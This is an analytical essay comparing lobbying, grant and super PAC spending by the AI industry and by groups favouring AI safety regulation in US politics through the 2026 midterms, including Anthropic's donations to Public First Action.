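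The gap is much smaller if the comparison covers only companies whose main business is AI models. OpenAI spent $1.76 million in 2024, according to *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025). The Center for AI Policy, a small nonprofit that lobbied on catastrophic risk, had spent $483,720 by the end of March 2025, according to Legis1, a site that tracks lobbying. Subtracting the $77,591 for early 2025 leaves about $406,000 from its first filing in December 2023 to the end of 2024. OpenAI therefore outspent this one nonprofit by about four to one. Some of OpenAI's money supported a bill to create a federal centre for AI research.

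By 2026, the comparison depends heavily on whether Anthropic is counted with industry or with safety advocates. In the first quarter it spent $1.6 million on lobbying against OpenAI's $1 million, so the company friendlier to regulation spent more. Critics of the spending reply could fairly point this out. But Anthropic had its own reasons to lobby. The Trump administration had moved to designate it a national security threat, and Anthropic hired several new lobbying firms during the dispute. Counting its whole budget as money for AI safety would repeat the mistake behind the $94 million figure.

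Industry still spends more when the larger technology companies are counted. Eleven of them, including Anthropic and OpenAI, spent $20 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, according to an analysis by the reform group Issue One that Fortune (2026) reported. If Anthropic's share of about $1.6 million is counted on the safety side, the other ten spent about $18.4 million. Nonprofits such as Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode would have had to spend $16.8 million that quarter to close the gap. Meta alone spent $26.29 million in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

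The disclosures support the claim that the companies that opposed safety rules have far larger lobbying operations than the groups that wanted the rules, but they don't establish how much more industry spent lobbying on those rules.

### Research grants, fellowships and advertising

Politico published two reports, five months apart, that seem to contradict each other. *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, from December 2023, described the spread through Washington of effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of them worry that AI could cause human extinction. Robin Hanson, an economist and former member of the movement, said of the support for AI policy fellows and staff that "the money is overwhelmingly lopsided" in favour of the people worried about extinction. He added that technologists who disagreed with them had no funding or organisations to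 respond with.

In May 2024 Politico reported a surge in lobbying against strict AI safety rules. IBM and Meta led a loose campaign, which included Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch, and argued that such rules would hand America's lead in AI to China. Politico found that the campaign had already persuaded some important lawmakers to soften their views. Representative Jay Obernolte, who chaired the House task force on AI, had talked with IBM and its allies for months and now called licences for frontier models "the wrong path".

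Both reports can be right, because the industry campaign grew after Hanson spoke and because they describe different kinds of spending. Hanson was talking about fellowships, which lobbying disclosures don't cover. The disclosures also omit grants for research and think tanks, where most of the philanthropic money went. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave RAND more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity in 2023. It gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at Berkeley, $5.5 million in 2016 and has given it another $11 million since. Politico put the funder's total support for think tanks and staffing programmes in Washington at hundreds of millions of dollars.

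These sums are much larger than anything safety groups reported as lobbying. Adding the RAND grants alone to the safety side's 2023 total would cut industry's advantage from over 80 to 1 to less than 10 to 1. Most of this money paid for research, and some of it had nothing to do with AI, so it would be wrong to count it all as campaigning. But it should not be ignored, because RAND played a crucial role in drafting President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, according to Politico. That is more influence than most lobbying campaigns achieve.

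The same adjustment would have to include what industry spends outside lobbying. Companies pay for advertising, public relations and think tanks, which the standard disclosures don't have to include. Forbes Tate Partners, one of the 20 lobbying firms with the most AI-related revenue in 2025, advises a defence company called TurbineOne on its messaging. Bloomberg Government noted that these fees stay private because the firm isn't registered to lobby for TurbineOne. Like safety funders, technology companies including Google and Microsoft were funding key congressional staffers in the AI debate, Politico reported in December 2023.

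Philanthropic funders also do some lobbying themselves. According to Legis1, Open Philanthropy's lobbying arm filed two reports of $110,000 each for the second quarter of 2026. Neither named an issue, so the lobbying may have been unrelated to AI.

Nobody has published a full account of this wider spending by both sides. It is safe to say that industry outspent safety groups on lobbying, but the philanthropic grants are too large to safely say the same about all attempts to influence AI policy. Some critics of Open Philanthropy regard it as part of the industry and would count its grants as industry spending.

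### Whether lobbying money buys results

People in Washington tend to think the industry's lobbying worked. In ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, lawmakers and lobbyists called the campaign a success because no bill to regulate AI had advanced. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argued in 2025 that the industry's spending was already getting results. It pointed out that President Trump had rescinded Biden's AI rules and that his AI Action Plan echoed many of the industry's arguments.

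Neither example shows that money decided the outcome. Congress fails to pass most bills, and Trump might have reversed Biden's policies whatever the companies spent. Hillier's *You (Probably) Don't Know How Pressure Politics Work* cites *Lobbying and Policy Change*, a 2009 book by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, which found no meaningful relationship between the money spent on an issue and the chance of winning.

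Defending existing policy does seem to help. Hillier cites research by the political scientist Christine Mahoney, in which 81 percent of US advocates defending the status quo reported at least some success, compared with 41 percent of those seeking change. Her US sample had only 65 cases, and the advocates judged their own results. But the pattern fits AI policy fairly well. Companies that opposed federal safety rules only had to keep Congress from acting. When they sought to change policy themselves, through the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, they failed because Senate Republicans objected.

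Lobbying may also work in a way that spending totals don't measure. Hillier favours Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff's 2006 theory that lobbyists mainly help legislators who already agree with them, by supplying research and draft text that the legislators' offices lack the staff to produce. If that is right, the congressional fellows described in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* do much the same job as industry lobbyists, and a few well-placed fellows could matter more than a large lobbying budget.

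Another objection to these counts is that some lobbyists work for both sides. The law firm Holland & Knight, for example, represents both Waymo, the driverless car company, and the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns against the harms of technology. This is a problem for counts of lobbyists or of firms' revenue, since neither separates the work done for one client from the work done for another. It matters less for totals by client, because each client's spending appears under its own name. Waymo and the Center for Humane Technology may not disagree about AI safety rules, and their disclosures don't record a position on them.

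## Election spending in 2025 and 2026

Election money is easier to assign to a side than lobbying money. Most of the election money passed through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. They must tell the Federal Election Commission (FEC) which candidate each of these payments, called independent expenditures, supported or opposed. In 2025 industry donors had far more money ready than anyone else, but by the November 2026 midterms the committees that favoured regulation had spent more on federal races.

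### Leading the Future

Leading the Future, the largest pro-industry network of super PACs, launched in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single national law that would override state AI laws. It started with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). By February 2026 it planned to spend $125 million, according to *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (Bloomberg Government, 2026).

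Leading the Future actually received much less than that. Its *FEC Form 3X* for August to December 2025 lists $50.3 million raised, $11 million spent and $39.3 million left. By the end of March 2026 it had raised a total of $75.5 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). About 99 percent of that came from three households. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had each given $25 million, and Brockman and his wife, Anna, had given $25 million between them.

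Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff objected. Conway's spokesman said that Conway regretted giving at all.

The lead committee mostly passes money to its affiliates, which include Think Big, which supports Democrats; American Mission, which supports Republicans; and Building the Future, which supports data centres. Adding up what each committee paid out would therefore count some money twice. Hashim and Irwin put the network's spending at $28.4 million by mid-October, with more than $20 million left. The Intercept put the remaining cash higher, at $34 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

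Even on the higher figure, the network had spent about $13 million of what it raised on something else. Some of it may have paid for staff and consultants, or for Build American AI, an affiliated 501(c)(4), which is a type of nonprofit that may lobby and do some political work, usually without naming its donors. The Intercept found that the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group says this broke disclosure rules.

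### Committees that favour regulation

Public First launched a few months after Leading the Future, to counter it. Its central organization is Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) founded by two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart. It is tied to three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats; Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans; and the bipartisan Public First PAC.

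Carson said in February 2026 that his group had raised nearly $50 million. By the end of June it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Both figures come from the group itself, and much of the money could not go to elections. In April the three super PACs had reported only $3.48 million in spending, and Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* suggested that Public First might be a "paper tiger". Within three months the network had spent several times that amount on a single primary.

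Guardrails Alliance, supported by tech workers and two unions of teachers and professors, spends mainly to defeat candidates backed by the AI industry. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that it had raised $11.7 million for its super PAC and its 501(c)(4) by mid-October. It opposes some Democrats as well as Republicans, and other Democrats have complained that this could help elect Republicans who are less inclined to regulate. Tomorrow Together, a newer group run by Democratic strategists, announced $4 million in spending against Republicans. The cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen funds another committee, You Can Push Back, which focuses mainly on AI regulation.

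Meta set up its own super PACs for state races, including the American Technology Excellence Project and a committee for California. It reportedly planned to spend about $65 million through them.

### The federal totals

*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), using figures from Transformer's tracker, reports that by 6 November 2026 pro-industry committees had spent $27.9 million on independent expenditures and committees favouring regulation had spent $44.4 million. The committees favouring regulation had therefore spent about 1.6 times as much.

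These totals are approximate. The $27.9 million is slightly less than the figure Hashim and Irwin gave for Leading the Future alone three weeks earlier, so at least one count must be incomplete or use a different definition. For the South Carolina Senate race, Gage found $3.2 million from the network in FEC records but $4.8 million in press reports. The writer Molly White, who runs another tracker, put spending by all AI super PACs at $79 million. The gap between the two sides is $16.5 million, so an error of a few million dollars would not change which side spent more.

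The larger total combines groups with different aims. Public First and its allies want binding rules on frontier models because they fear a catastrophe. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together are more concerned with who controls AI, and want to make the industry's money a liability for politicians who take it. If those two groups spent all of the $11.7 million and $4 million mentioned above, Public First and the others account for about $28.7 million. So safety groups in the narrower sense, including the company-linked ones, roughly matched the pro-industry committees' spending in federal races.

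The count also leaves out state races, which the FEC doesn't cover. Chenoweth (2026) reported in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* that both sides were spending on these races. About a quarter of Meta's planned $65 million would have closed the federal gap, unless groups favouring regulation spent comparable sums in the states.

Independent expenditures also exclude nonprofit advertising that doesn't tell people how to vote. Both networks have a 501(c)(4) that can pay for such ads. A third, led by Taylor Budowich, a former deputy chief of staff to President Trump, said it planned to spend $100 million, most of which could not go to political campaigns. Donations directly to candidates are not independent expenditures either. Curi's figure of $48 million for the safety side by mid-October does include individual donors, among them AI researchers.

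Committees had to file post-election reports by 3 December. Those reports should change the spending totals little, because committees must report large independent expenditures within 48 hours, or 24 hours in the last weeks of a campaign. The reports matter more for identifying donors. Building the Future had reported no donations up to 30 September, yet it spent $2.51 million supporting one Senate candidate, according to Transformer.

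### The New York primary

The most expensive contest was the June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in central Manhattan. The candidates included Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and the sponsor of the RAISE Act. By 19 February, a Leading the Future committee had spent $1.1 million on advertisements and messages attacking him, and Public First's Democratic arm had spent $450,000 in response, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).

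Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found in FEC records that the two networks spent a total of $21.3 million for and against Bores, or 42 percent of all their spending on primaries. Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million of that, which leaves about $13.1 million from Public First. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts Public First's share at about $15 million, which would raise the total to about $23 million. On either count, Public First spent at least one and a half times as much supporting Bores as Leading the Future spent opposing him.

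Bores lost anyway, finishing second to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future had defeated its target, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and in the autumn he endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

An attack like this can still work if it frightens other candidates into silence. But Leading the Future's early fundraising seems to have prompted some donors to support candidates open to regulation. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund in New York, told Curi that he began giving to such candidates because he feared a "very deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity" would intimidate them. He did not want a repeat of 2024, when cryptocurrency money shaped the positions of most candidates.

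### The general election

After the primaries, the AI super PACs mostly avoided close races. Sledge calculated in late October that contested general-election races had received only 5 percent of their direct spending. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Some of its choices had little to do with stopping regulation. For example, it spent $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

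This makes win rates a poor measure of influence. Leading the Future modelled itself on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races that Gage lists. It spent the most on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. The network also backed Aaron Flint in Montana, with about $590,000, and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, with $509,000 in her primary. White (2026) reports in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that Alliance for a Better Future, an allied conservative group, lost Senate races in Maine, Michigan,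 Iowa and Kansas.

The Democrats whom Public First backed won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and was elected to Congress from San Francisco. Most of the Republicans it backed lost, although Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska kept his seat. Every candidate whom Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed in the general election lost. Gage counts this as 11 out of 11, but that counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice, because both groups opposed him. There were ten candidates, nine of them Republicans.

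The Democrats won more than 40 House seats from the Republicans, which could explain most of these results even if AI money had no effect. Groups with no particular interest in AI had similar results. PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* (2026) shows that SLF PAC, the main super PAC for Republican Senate candidates, spent only 3 percent of its $345 million on winners, while its Democratic counterpart, WinSenate, spent all of its $281 million on winners.

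Florida's 25th district offers a small test of whether party mattered more than money. Leading the Future backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First, which favours regulation, backed the Republican, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won, in line with the national swing to the Democrats. That swing poorly explains the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whom Guardrails Alliance opposed, but one race can't establish that the group's spending caused his loss. A better test would compare the candidates these groups targeted with similar candidates of the same party whom they didn't target.

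Voters were also angry about data centres, which they rejected in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. That anger probably hurt candidates with industry support, regardless of how much the committees spent. But voters who oppose data centres do not necessarily support safety rules, because they may object to electricity bills or noise and have no opinion on frontier models.

### Anthropic's donations

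Reports differ on how much Anthropic gave Public First Action because it gave twice. It announced $20 million on 12 February 2026 and another $20 million on 21 July, $40 million in all. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million before the second gift, so Anthropic has supplied less than 40 percent of the group's money.

Journalists first described the February donation as money for candidates. In April, Anthropic told Transformer that it had barred the group from using the donation to influence federal elections. Anthropic disclosed this only after Transformer asked whether the donation complied with a law against political contributions by government contractors. In July, Anthropic (2026) said that both donations were only for public education and policy work, and that the group could not use them to influence any federal, state or local election.

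The $40 million therefore should not be included in the $44.4 million in independent expenditures. It may still have helped indirectly, since other donors' money is free for elections if Anthropic pays for the education work. Tax rules also bar a 501(c)(4) from making election work its primary activity. Lawyers usually take this to mean that election work must be less than half of the group's spending, so each restricted dollar it spends on education lets it spend almost one more unrestricted dollar on candidates.

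Education can also look a lot like campaigning. In an advertisement, Public First Action said that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked voters to urge him to support AI safeguards. It did not tell anyone how to vote, so the advertisement did not necessarily count as political activity under the tax rules.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally donated $1 million to a super PAC favouring regulation, according to *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Some of the company's researchers gave to Public First's committees. Anthropic also set up AnthroPAC, a conventional committee that can give directly to candidates of both parties. Employees fund it voluntarily and may each contribute up to $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and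 Candidates* (2026).

Critics can treat all of this as industry money. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) groups Anthropic with OpenAI, Andreessen and Horowitz as "Big AI", and puts their combined gifts to super PACs and nonprofits at more than $180 million. Campaign Legal Center objects to wealthy donors buying influence, which is a broader complaint than regulatory capture. But critics like Sacks, who accuse Anthropic of seeking regulation for its own benefit, can use the same grouping. On this view, the midterms were a contest between two parts of the industry that wanted different rules.

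Anthropic's policy aims lend some support to the critics' charge. In July it called for governments to have a way to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe, which is closer to licensing than anything in SB 53. Anthropic also wants tighter controls on chip exports and action against "distillation attacks", in which a rival trains its own model on another company's outputs. These measures may be good for national security, but they would also hinder some of Anthropic's competitors.

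When Anthropic (2026) announced the first gift, it denied that the policies were for its own benefit, saying they meant "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". It added that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models. Like Amodei's later reply to Sacks, this is a weak answer to start-ups that hope to reach the frontier.

A better reply is that Anthropic's support for the safety campaign does not show that the industry supports it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of a leading venture capital firm supplied nearly all of the money opposing it. If safety rules protected incumbents as a group, Brockman would have had good reason to join Anthropic's campaign, but he paid to oppose it. Like the companies' positions on bills, this counts against a joint effort by the leading developers, but Anthropic may still have sought an advantage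 for itself.

Supporters of regulation also say that many of the donors are employees acting against their employers' line. This is true of some, such as Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI, who gave to the safety side. OpenAI staff also helped persuade Brockman to withdraw his second donation. OpenAI employees who give to the safety side may own shares in the company and so could gain if regulation entrenched it, but that would mean they understand its commercial interests better than Brockman, its president, does. The reply doesn't apply to Anthropic's employees, whose donations are in line with their company's position. It also doesn't apply to Aryan Bhatt, another donor Curi names, who works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety.

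How much Anthropic's involvement affects the comparison depends on what else a critic excludes. Excluding only the company's restricted gifts does not change the totals, because the FEC count never included them. Excluding Public First and all the other safety committees would leave roughly $16 million from Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, against $27.9 million from the pro-industry side. Industry would then have spent more, but only because the count would exclude most of the money that supported regulation, including donations from people with no connection to Anthropic.
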